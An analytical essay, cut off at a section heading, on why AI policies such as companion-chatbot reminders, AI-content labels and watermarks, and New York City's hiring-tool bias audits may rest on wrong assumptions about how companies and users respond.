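# AI policies that rest on wrong assumptions about how companies and users will respond

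## How a rule is supposed to change behaviour, and where the chain can break

Governments regulate artificial intelligence mostly by requiring companies to label something, test it, publish a document, pay for damage or report a number. Legislators usually impose these duties so that fewer people are deceived, discriminated against or hurt, and they rely on companies and users to respond in ways that achieve this. An AI policy rests on a wrong assumption when companies or users don't respond, or respond differently than legislators expected.

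A small New York rule illustrates the parts of this chain. Since 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025), the state has required every operator of an "AI companion", a chatbot built for continuing personal conversation, to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. The official text, the New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025), requires this notice at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while the conversation continues. The opening notice is not required more than once a day.

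The section gives no reason for the duty. Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo reconstructed one in an opinion paper of February 2026. According to UW-Milwaukee's summary, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, the reasoning is that people who remember that the chatbot cannot feel anything will be less likely to grow close to it or dependent on it. This chain has five links.

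1. The operator shows the notice on time.
2. The user notices it and takes it in.
3. The notice changes what the user believes, or has in mind, about the chatbot.
4. The user becomes less attached, or talks to it less.
5. Less attachment means less harm, such as isolation or self-harm.

Rivals also matter, since a company outside New York's reach can keep offering a companion that never interrupts. Other legislatures have nonetheless widely copied the duty. By September 2026, twelve states had passed companion chatbot laws, all of which require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, according to Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*.

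Such a chain is a theory of change, the stated or implied sequence of causes by which a policy should produce its result. Most theories of change are too vague for any outcome to refute. A causal model makes the chain explicit enough to test by stating who changes what, in response to what, and by how much. Writing one out can reveal problems before anyone collects data. For example, a user who opens the app nine times a day for twenty minutes spends three hours a day on it, yet on a plain reading one daily notice satisfies the New York law, because no single conversation lasts three hours.

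### Theory failure and implementation failure

Suppose companion chatbots are required to show users reminder notices, and after a year they do as much damage as before. If operators never showed the notices and nobody checked, this is implementation failure, and the result is no evidence about whether reminders work. If every operator showed every notice and users stayed as attached as ever, it is theory failure: companies carried out the rule as written, but it didn't have the expected effect. Implementation failure calls for inspections and penalties, while theory failure calls for a different rule, because enforcing the old one harder only makes it more expensive. Legislators who mistake implementation failure for theory failure may repeal a rule that was never tried.

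Telling them apart takes evidence from the middle of the chain, which an experiment can supply. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment from the week before that date, in which 1,500 UK adults each talked to a chatbot that argued for a position on a policy issue. The chatbot was the same for everyone and only the notice differed. Attitudes moved towards the chatbot's position by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale with no notice and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label.

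Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% recalled it afterwards. It probably made no difference because it told them nothing new. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 to 99% said they had been talking to an AI. This is a small example of theory failure, limited to one outcome (persuasion) and one short conversation. Another group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the side it would take and the order to hide its aim, and their attitudes moved only 6.3 points.

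Outside a laboratory, the middle of the chain, where companies and users respond to a rule, is mostly hard to observe. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that the platforms suspected of causing psychological harm often hold the only data on user behaviour that could reveal it. California's companion chatbot law of 2025, SB 243, requires operators to report to the state every year from July 2027, but it limits those reports to the number of crisis-line referrals and a description of the operator's suicide protocols (AGORA, *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)*, 2025). The law also requires a reminder every three hours for users whom the operator knows to be minors, but the reports will not show whether the reminder shortens conversations.

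### What firms and users can do

A firm has more choices than obeying and disobeying. The chatbot laws leave room for all of these:

- It complies as intended, and shows the reminder in a form that users take in.
- It complies minimally, with one grey line of text, on time.
- It complies more widely than required, and reminds users everywhere because one version of the product is cheaper to run than several.
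- It restructures to fall outside the rule, for instance by turning its companion into a "productivity" tool.
- It shifts the activity elsewhere, to a softer jurisdiction or to a business customer who takes on the risky part.
- It passes on the cost, which Curl and Rozenshtein regard as the usual fate of compliance costs.
- It withdraws, by closing minors' accounts or leaving the state.
- It ignores the rule and bets that nobody will sue.

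How attractive each option looks depends on how the law is drafted. SB 243 exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, and Tobey and colleagues found similar exceptions for business uses in every state's law except Hawaii's. SB 243's special protections for minors apply only when an operator "knows" a user is a minor, so an operator can avoid them by not finding out users' ages. Lawyers use the term "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Colorado's and Georgia's laws address this by requiring operators to make a commercially reasonable effort to estimate age, though Georgia's does so only where the risk of sexually explicit content warrants it.

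A company's willingness to risk a lawsuit depends on the remedy. In California, an injured user can claim at least $1,000 per violation. A newer New York law bans a dozen "unsafe" chatbot features for under-18s from 1 January 2027, and the attorney general will be able to seek the shutdown of a chatbot under it (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Legislators sometimes make withdrawing a service one way to comply. A California law of September 2026 requires social media companies either to drop features such as infinite scroll for users under 16 or to keep those users off altogether (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

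Users have their own list:

- They respond as hoped, and rely on the product less.
- They miss the notice, or stop seeing it after the tenth time.
- They read it and learn nothing, because they knew.
- They think a little less of the product and go on following its advice.
- They react against it, and feel more alone or confide more.
- They take it as a sign that somebody has checked the product.
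- They get round it, for instance by giving a false age.
- They switch to a product that has no such notice.
- They give up the product, along with whatever good it did them.

There is decent evidence that people can think less of a product and still be influenced by it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect on any outcome. A banner warning that the chatbot may agree with people even when they are wrong lowered trust in it and made people less inclined to use it again. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, or more willing to apologise, though the estimates leave room for a small benefit, up to about a fifth of a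 standard deviation on people's sense of being right.

### Merton, Lucas and Goodhart

In a 1936 essay on the unanticipated consequences of purposive social action, the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave five reasons why people who act deliberately get results they did not want. The first is ignorance. Merton called "the existing state of knowledge" the most obvious limit on foresight, in a passage Chopra quotes in *Robert Merton On The Importance Of Knowledge For Analyzing Social Actions*. The second is error, particularly the assumption that what worked before will work again. Third, people may want the immediate result so badly that they do not consider the others. Fourth, they may act on basic values, doing what seems right in itself without asking what follows. Fifth, a public prediction can defeat itself. In Merton's example, Marx's forecast of growing misery among workers helped to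 spur the organising that averted it.

Liza's *Regulation for Systemic Artificial Intelligence Safety* applies all five of Merton's causes of unanticipated consequences to AI rules. Its examples of error include the mistaken belief that a technical standard is feasible. Warning labels look like a case of the habit Merton described, of assuming that what worked before will work again. Ibrahim and colleagues note that labels reduce belief in false news stories, and legislators have since applied them to AI flattery. But flattery is about the reader, who may be much less ready to discount it than a false story about the outside world.

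In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made a narrower point that is more damaging to forecasts. Forecasters used past data to estimate how firms and households behave, then used those estimates to predict the effect of a new policy. But people had formed that behaviour under the old policy, and they change it when the policy changes. In the standard example, past data showed low unemployment alongside high inflation, so governments tried to lower unemployment by allowing more inflation. This stopped working once workers and firms came to expect the inflation.

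The Lucas critique applies to the most encouraging result above, the 6.3 points. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured it on people who had never seen such a disclosure, and they quoted the instructions truthfully. If a law required such disclosures everywhere, users might tire of them, and campaigns would have a reason to write blander instructions. The researchers raise milder versions of both worries and conclude that such disclosures would have to be binding and open to audit.

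Goodhart's law, in its popular form, is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, was writing about the money supply in 1975 when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once an authority relies on it for control. The same problem can affect a measure that a regulator watches, such as California's count of crisis referrals. An operator can lower the count by detecting distress less well, or raise it by showing the hotline number at the slightest hint of distress, without any change in the number of users in danger.

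### Two calculations

Suppose each of the five links in New York's chain has an 80% chance of holding, regardless of whether the others hold. The chance that all five hold is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the policy would fail about two times in three even though each step is likely to work. For the whole chain to have an 80% chance of holding, each link would need about a 96% chance.

The chain's odds depend heavily on whether its links are independent. If they all hold or fail together, the whole chain can be as likely to hold as any one link, 80%. A rule may also work by a second route, since having to interrupt conversations might lead designers to build in natural stopping points. If two independent routes each have a 33% chance of working, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. But a single weak link can greatly lower the odds. If the links are independent and one has a 10% chance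 of holding while the other four have 80% each, the whole chain has a 4% chance.

This is an argument for shorter chains. SB 1119, a second California chatbot law, signed in September 2026, limits the time that minors spend and does not rely on their reading anything. The June version, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), capped a child's conversation at one hour and the daily total at two, unless a parent changed the settings. Nobody has to believe or feel anything for that to work, though the operator still has to know who is a child. (A child on those defaults would also never reach SB 243's three-hour reminder.)

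The other calculation concerns people who move. Suppose everyone starts out using products that a new rule will cover, and harm runs at 10 incidents per million uses. The rule works, and the rate in those products falls to 6. Products outside its reach run at 20. If a share *s* of use moves to them, the overall rate is

6 × (1 − *s*) + 20 × *s* = 6 + 14*s*

which passes 10 once *s* exceeds 4/14, or about 29%. Beyond that point the rule backfires, leaving people worse off than they would have been without it. At 40% the overall rate is 11.6, an increase of 16%. An agency that counted incidents only in the products it regulates would meanwhile record a fall of 64%, partly because they had become safer and partly because their users had left.

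The threshold rises to about 37% if the rule also makes people use chatbots 10% less overall, and falls if the people who leave are the ones most at risk. If the outside products are no worse than the covered ones were before the rule, switching cannot raise harm above its original level. Paz (2025) argues in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI regulation often displaces harm instead of removing it, but gives no data. Under the formula, settling the matter in a given case requires data on how many users moved and how dangerous their new products are.

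### When an assumption counts as mistaken

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo think New York's chain breaks in the middle. People in relationships with chatbots already know that the chatbot is not human, and form strong attachments anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it is not human and will not judge them, and confiding builds closeness. Reminding an isolated person that their one source of comfort is not a person could deepen their distress.

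These are good reasons to doubt the assumption, but they don't refute it. The researchers say that evidence does not support it, which is a weaker claim than saying that evidence contradicts it, and they present their own prediction of harm as a hypothesis to be tested. The two experiments come closer to a refutation, but neither measured attachment or followed anyone beyond one conversation. An assumption should be called mistaken only after someone has applied the rule, or a close copy of it, measured what the rule is meant to change, and found no change or the wrong one. For the reminders, that would mean following regular users of a companion app for months, some with the reminders and some without.

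Many of the assumptions behind AI labels, audits, safety documents and liability are also contested but not refuted. Predictions that a rule will fail should be tested just as strictly. Liza expects that burdened firms may relocate or comply only on paper. That is also a theory of change, and its first link, that the rule costs a firm more than the market is worth, can be checked. Lecher reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, urged a veto of California's social media law, arguing that it would amount to a full ban for under-16s. That forecast will be easy to check once companies have to choose, by counting how many platforms drop the features and how many drop teenagers.

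## Labels on AI-generated content

New York's reminder interrupts a conversation the user has chosen to have with a machine. Labels on AI-generated content are for people who may not know that a machine was involved, such as someone scrolling past a realistic video of a politician's arrest. China and the EU both have disclosure mandates (legal duties to publish or label something) for such content. Their effect depends on how people react to the disclosure.

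Legislators assume, roughly, that the company whose AI made the content will mark it, that the mark will survive copying and sharing, and that the platform where the content ends up will detect the mark and show a label. They also assume that viewers will notice the label, understand it, and fall for fewer deceptions. This could mean that viewers learn that AI made a picture, stop believing a false caption, or resist an argument, and researchers who measured these outcomes separately got different results.

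Visible labels on AI-generated content are meant for people, and machine-readable marks are meant for software. A machine-readable mark is either in the data attached to a file or in the content itself, as a watermark. These marks can be lost when people share the content, and some people remove them on purpose, so platforms can't rely on marks alone.

### Ten months of compulsory labels in China

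China's rules give duties to almost everyone involved in making and sharing AI-generated content. Under its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, an AI service must attach hidden data to everything it generates, identifying the service and the item. It must add a visible label if the content might confuse the public. Platforms must check for the hidden data, label what they find, and also label content that looks AI-generated. Users must declare AI content when they post it. App stores must check that their apps comply. A mandatory national standard sets details such as the width of the visible mark.

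*Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, 2026) follows each of these groups through nearly ten months of enforcement. AI services label their output, but the measures let a user ask for a copy without the visible label, as an artist might for a finished work, if the service sets out the user's duties in an agreement and keeps a record for at least six months. The internet company ByteDance handles unmarked output differently across its products. Dramart, for short videos, steers users to the unmarked option with an explanation of the law. Dreamina, an image and video generator, gives free users marked output and paying subscribers unmarked output. Seedance 2.0, which ByteDance offers abroad, where the measures don't apply, leaves the mark off by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN.

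Charging for the unmarked version is apparently legal, since the measures set no pricing rule and the hidden data has to stay in the file. But it comes close to the gray area between legal avoidance and illegal evasion. The exemption exists for professional and commercial needs, and a subscription fee doesn't separate users by need, since a forger can pay it as easily as an illustrator. Qian regards how much services profit from this as speculative.

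Platforms labelled some human-made content as AI-generated and left some AI-generated content unlabelled. In February 2026 a researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk found many unlabelled AI videos on Rednote, a social media app. In early June, after another enforcement campaign had begun, Qian still found many there and on WeChat. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problem content, including unlabelled AI content, in two months. People in China upload more than 130 million videos a day, so that is about one removal for every 8,000 uploads.

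Meanwhile, platforms flagged human work as AI. Rednote and Weibo users complained about flags on posts they had written themselves using a popular template, and some digital artists began livestreaming their drawing to prove that a person was doing it. Qian argues that the two errors reinforce each other, because false flags push people to look for ways around labelling, which makes detection even harder.

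Part of the trouble is that detectors do worse on mixed content. Commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% on real images that AI had only partly changed. Platforms also have different motives for policing AI content. Rednote handled over a million cases of AI misconduct between January and April 2026, arguably going well beyond what the state required, because automated accounts threaten the human contact its community depends on. A platform that earns money from traffic has less reason to look for such misconduct.

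Most of these problems are failures of implementation, and most occur on the platforms. Some AI-generated content gets through the platforms unlabelled, but nobody can say how much. Qian gives no rate for missed videos or false flags, and the national standard sets the size of a label but no minimum accuracy for finding unlabelled content. This evidence also doesn't show whether Chinese viewers have become harder to fool.

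### Article 50 and the platforms

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires developers, which it calls providers, to put machine-readable marks on the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must visibly disclose deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. Both duties have applied since 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. A code of practice explains how to comply. About 190 organisations signed it, according to the news site GeekWire, but only 82 signed the section on marking, including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

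Neither duty requires a platform to look for the marks. Social media companies come under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels on deepfakes among the measures that the largest platforms might take against serious risks but does not make them compulsory. The AI Act also places no disclosure duty on people who post in a purely personal capacity. A deepfake can therefore reach viewers who never learn that the AI developer marked it, without anyone breaking a clear rule.

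In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded output from ten popular AI tools, carrying standard marks, to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads. They also commonly stripped the marks afterwards, which leaves the next platform no mark to detect. The team then collected 10,722 public posts, using keywords tied to AI and to risks that the Digital Services Act covers, and had experts examine 500 of them. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, which had a median of 160,000 views. The lower rate would be expected if many deepfakes arrive without a readable mark, though the two samples differ in other ways.

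Labelling has improved since June 2025, when the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content it identified on TikTok and under a quarter on Instagram. Creators had added most of them themselves, whereas all four platforms now add labels automatically. But the audits sampled different content, and the newer audit appeared a month after Article 50 took effect, so it can't show whether the law contributed to the improvement. Platforms also have a reason to limit labelling. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which people engaged less with content that carried an AI label.

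### The Claude watermark

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, applied Article 50's marking requirement far more widely than the law demands. In August 2026 it announced that every Claude model launched in the EU from 2 August would mark its output in every country where the company offers Claude. Users can't turn the marks off. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text gets a watermark, and supported files such as images get a signed note in their metadata under the C2PA industry standard.

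Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that the company applied the watermark worldwide to comply with EU law because it did not "yet have a durable way to scope it by region". In early December, as the grace period ended, the watermark still applied everywhere, and Anthropic had extended it to older models such as Claude Opus 3. China's rule did not affect ByteDance's users abroad because ByteDance runs a separate service for them, whereas Anthropic serves the same models everywhere.

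The dispute that followed centers on how the watermark works. A language model writes roughly one word at a time, giving each candidate a probability and using a random number to choose among them. Suppose the next word could be "grey" with a probability of 60% or "overcast" with 40%. In simplified form, the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "grey" if it falls below 0.6. The watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, instead computes the number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Over many texts "grey" still appears about 60% of the time, but anyone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether the words fit them.

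Each word that matches the watermark key is weak evidence of a watermark, but the evidence adds up over a passage. If a passage has 20 places where two words were equally likely, a human writer would match the key at all 20 about once in a million times. With only five such places, one human passage in 32 would match by chance. The watermark cannot mark a word where only one is right, as after "2 + 2 =". According to Search Engine Journal, the code of practice does not require a watermark on free-form text under 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

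Some writers objected to the idea itself. In Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’* (2026), the blogger John Gruber wrote that he expects a tool to choose the best words it can, and that the marking ought to be "poison to the Claude brand". He objected more strongly after Anthropic explained the method, and Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) accuses the company of corrupting the meaning of its text. 404 Media's *Anthropic’s Text Watermarking Proves AI Companies Do Not Care at All* adds that AI companies treat words as interchangeable.

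Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to a portion of its Gemini traffic and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Human raters who compared marked and unmarked answers also saw no difference in quality. Anthropic reports the same from its internal testing. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, says that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters discussed the 200-token threshold with major developers for that reason. Ratings like these could miss a loss that only a careful stylist would notice. But Gruber compares watermarked models with a tool that always picks the best word, and unmarked models don't do that either, because they already choose at random when several words are about equally good.

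A second objection is that watermarks also mark text that the law exempts. Article 50 does not require marks when an AI only assists with standard editing, and the European Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, points out that a watermark built into the model marks text whether the AI drafted all of it or only corrected a comma, while a publisher may print a wholly AI-written article with no label if a named person signs it off. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the case of a press office that uses Claude only to tidy a release its staff had drafted.

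Anthropic's explanation, published a day after Stan's article, answers part of it. The watermark attaches only to words that Claude chooses, so a proofread email, in which nearly all the words are the writer's own, will often contain too little of it to detect, while a translation carries it in full. The explanation doesn't help with files, because any supported file that Claude produces gets the signed note, however small the change. Anthropic also says that detecting the watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, so a teacher or employer who treats it as proof of authorship will sometimes accuse the wrong person. Educational organisations are among those that can apply to use the detector.

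Loupia's *Claude se met à marquer les textes de ses utilisateurs* (2026) reported that several subscribers to Max, a premium Claude plan, were cancelling and complaining on X. Ubergizmo's *Claude AI Faces Wave Of Cancellations Over New Invisible Watermark Feature* (2026) described a "noticeable wave" of cancellations. These reports are evidence that some users were angry, but showing that Anthropic lost business because of the rule would require subscription counts from before and after August and a comparison with rival products. Users who object would also gain little by switching to Google or OpenAI, since both signed the same marking commitments.

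Ordinary readers can't see the watermark. Anthropic offers text detection only in a private preview, mainly to regulators, police, the media, fact-checkers, researchers and similar bodies. Publishers must disclose AI text only when it concerns matters of public interest, and the law firm Barnes & Thornburg notes that ordinary marketing does not automatically count. For most text, the watermark can therefore protect readers only if an institution checks for it and tells them what it found.

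### What viewers do with a label

People notice visible AI labels in the laboratory but may overlook them on real platforms. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people looking at faces labelled "Made with AI", labelled "Made by a human", or unlabelled. Labels drew attention within a fraction of a second, and a wrong label led to a measurable reassessment of the face. But many people in the focus groups run by Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, had not noticed AI labels even on platforms that already used them.

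Viewers misread a label about how an image was made as a judgment on whether the story is true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people in the EU and the US 24 social media posts each and asked whether they believed the claim in each post. Half the images were AI-made and half human-made, and half of each kind illustrated a false claim. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were wrong or missing on a third of the posts.

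For false claims with AI images, labels helped a little: people rejected 84.9% of them when the image carried a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims with AI images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made photographs. On balance they became slightly worse at telling true from false. The researchers measured this with

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

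where H is the share of true claims that a person accepts, F is the share of false claims that the person accepts, and z converts each share into standard deviations. Someone who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a tiny difference that only just reached statistical significance. The lost belief in true stories may matter little for now, because news organisations seldom illustrate them with realistic AI images. The researchers had to rewrite captions to get enough examples.

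The extra belief in unlabelled falsehoods has a precedent in fact-checking. When only some false stories carry a warning, readers find the others more credible, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Altay and Gilardi found no such effect when they tested AI labels on news headlines. One likely reason for the difference is that people use photographs as evidence in a way that they don't use headlines. Another is that Höltervennhoff and colleagues told the labelled groups that the platform had a system for labelling images, which could lead them to infer that an image without a label had passed a check.

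Patchy labelling makes this side effect more important. Suppose a label cuts belief in a false claim by 2.8 points, as in that experiment, while AI images that slip through unlabelled gain *g* points of belief. If platforms label a share *c* of the images, the net reduction in belief is

2.8*c* − *g*(1 − *c*)

At 33% coverage, which the platform audit found for deepfakes, labels do more good than harm only if *g* is below about 1.4 points. At 61% coverage, the limit is about 4.4 points. Höltervennhoff and colleagues conclude that *g* is above zero, but its size on a real feed is unknown.

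Labels do even less to reduce persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that by 0.11 points compared with no label (confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96), although nearly everyone who saw the label believed it. The label also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it.

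In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, a line at the end attributed the article to ChatGPT. These readers rated it 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale than the other half did, and were slightly less interested in the policy. The label did not change their support for the policy.

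Several differences could explain the conflicting results on accuracy. Gallegos and colleagues credited "an expert AI model", which may reassure people, while Wang and colleagues named ChatGPT at a time when 53% of the Britons they asked had heard little or nothing about generative AI. The penalty was 0.16 points smaller among readers who had first seen a short explanation of the technology, so it may shrink as people get used to AI. The British sample was also more representative, and trust in the facts matters more for a news report than for an argument.

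Labels didn't change policy support in either experiment, and the chatbot experiment in the previous section gave the same result. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that logical, evidence-based messages are credible whoever writes them. That would also explain why labels have slightly more effect on images, since readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, but a photograph is useful as evidence only if a camera took it.

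Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing the use of AI reduced trust in the person or organisation that disclosed it, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory (reported in LeeYouk 2026, *Unspectacular Feed*). This is consistent with the persuasion results, because trust in a person matters when the work is hard to check, such as a consultant's advice, and much less when the reasons are on the page. The finding does undermine the assumption that users will declare AI content honestly. Users who don't declare it avoid the loss of trust unless somebody catches them, which on the audit's figures happens to a minority of deepfakes. One of the two creators LeeYouk interviewed had not disclosed small AI edits for fear that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-made and scroll past. Meta faced a similar problem, and replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI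 info" after users protested that it had wrongly flagged their images.

### Choice and tracing

Defenders of labels can accept all of this and still want them because, as Gallegos and colleagues point out, labels can help people decide what to read and watch, whether or not they change what anyone believes. In Höltervennhoff's experiment, 75.7% of those who saw labels would like them on real platforms, and 13.5% would not. The drop in interest that Wang and colleagues measured may be an example of this benefit, if some readers prefer to spend their time on human writing.

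More detailed labels may help viewers choose better. LeeYouk built a feed in which creators can mark the parts of an image that AI changed and say why. Fifteen viewers who tried it said they noticed partial edits more, but liking the disclosure didn't consistently lead them to trust what the image showed.

Investigators can also use marks to trace content. The mark has to survive and an investigator has to check it, but viewers don't have to notice or understand it. China's marks allow the most tracing, because the hidden data identifies the service and the item, and the services keep logs. Police could use this to find someone who faked an official statement, but also to find a satirist. Claude's marks hold no information about the user, and the free tool described in Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* shows only that Claude may have made or processed a file. A fact-checker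 can use that to question a picture without learning who spread it.

Tracing works worst against determined deceivers, who have the strongest reason to remove a mark. Marks on genuine material don't have this weakness, because the person who filmed a real event wants the mark to survive. Some cameras already attach signed records to their photographs, and YouTube shows a "Captured with a camera" notice when such a record confirms that a video is authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues recommend exploring this kind of certification alongside AI labels. However, viewers who learn to look for the notice may come to doubt genuine footage that lacks it.

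## Bias audits and human review of automated decisions

Job applicants have a much stronger reason to read a company's disclosures than people scrolling past a labeled picture do, and New York City has relied on applicants to make hiring software fairer. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It applies to "automated employment decision tools", software that scores, ranks or sorts candidates for a job or promotion.

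The theory is roughly that employers pay independent auditors to test their tools for race and sex bias and publish the results, and applicants avoid employers whose tools look unfair. Employers, worried about losing candidates and about lawsuits, should then demand fairer tools from vendors or stop using them, and discrimination should fall. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study that sent students to look for the published audits, describes much the same chain. The city depends heavily on it because the law sets no limit on bias, so an employer can publish a very bad result, keep using the tool and still comply.

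### What the law requires

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects from the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool sends 40% of men and 30% of women on to an interview, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 justifies a closer look but doesn't prove discrimination.

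Employers must repeat the audit every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates that they use such a tool. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the notice must also tell people they have a right to opt out. But an employer has to offer another process only where another law requires one, for instance because of a disability, according to *Null Compliance*. Most applicants who dislike the tool can avoid it only by not applying.

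New York City's audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. In 2023 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, reached its first settlement over hiring software, for $365,000. That software automatically rejected older applicants, which a New York City audit would not have checked for. The city's rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data among the problems they met in building software to automate these audits.

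The employer decides whether the law applies, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If an employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, the interview 35% and experience 25%, the law covers the tool. A second employer that uses the same software but gives the interview 40% and the score 35% needs no audit. Having a manager nominally review the scores doesn't exempt an employer if the score still counts for more than any other criterion. Someone who applied to both companies could have no way of knowing why only one of them published an audit.

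### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for audits and notices as a job seeker would. They spent up to half an hour checking each employer's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Across 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

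About 95% of employers had no visible audit, but that doesn't mean they were all breaking the law. An employer may not use such a tool, may use one without having heard of the law, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. It may still be looking for an auditor, or may have a finished audit that it prefers not to publish. It may have sent its notices by email, which is allowed, or put the documents on a page that is hard to find. Some of these are violations and others are legal, but an outsider can't tell which applies.

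The researchers use the term "null compliance" for cases where a missing audit can't be counted as a violation because outsiders don't know whether the law applied. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because nobody knows how many employers should have complied. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The students also didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notices sent only to applicants.

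### Why an employer might hide a bad audit

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers published fell below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in interviews for a companion study from 2024, people in the audit industry told Groves and colleagues that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool that the law covered and then declined to post the audit. The students' professors also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

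Employers also left out a fifth of the ratios, because the rules let them exclude any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous applicants.

Hiding a bad audit result can cost an employer less than publishing it. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 over a year. If the employer thinks it has a 1% chance of paying that, the expected cost of hiding the result is about $5,500. Publishing the result gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue for discrimination. If a suit costs $365,000, the size of the EEOC settlement, publishing costs more than hiding once it raises the chance of a suit by about 1.5 percentage points. If the city caught half of the employers who hid their results, publishing would have to raise that chance by 75 points before it cost more.

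The threat of federal enforcement has since weakened. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal outcomes alone, the kind that impact ratios support. Private plaintiffs can still sue. The order makes publishing a bad ratio somewhat safer, but it also removes some of the pressure to fix the tool that the policy relied on.

### The Comptroller's audit and what changed in 2026

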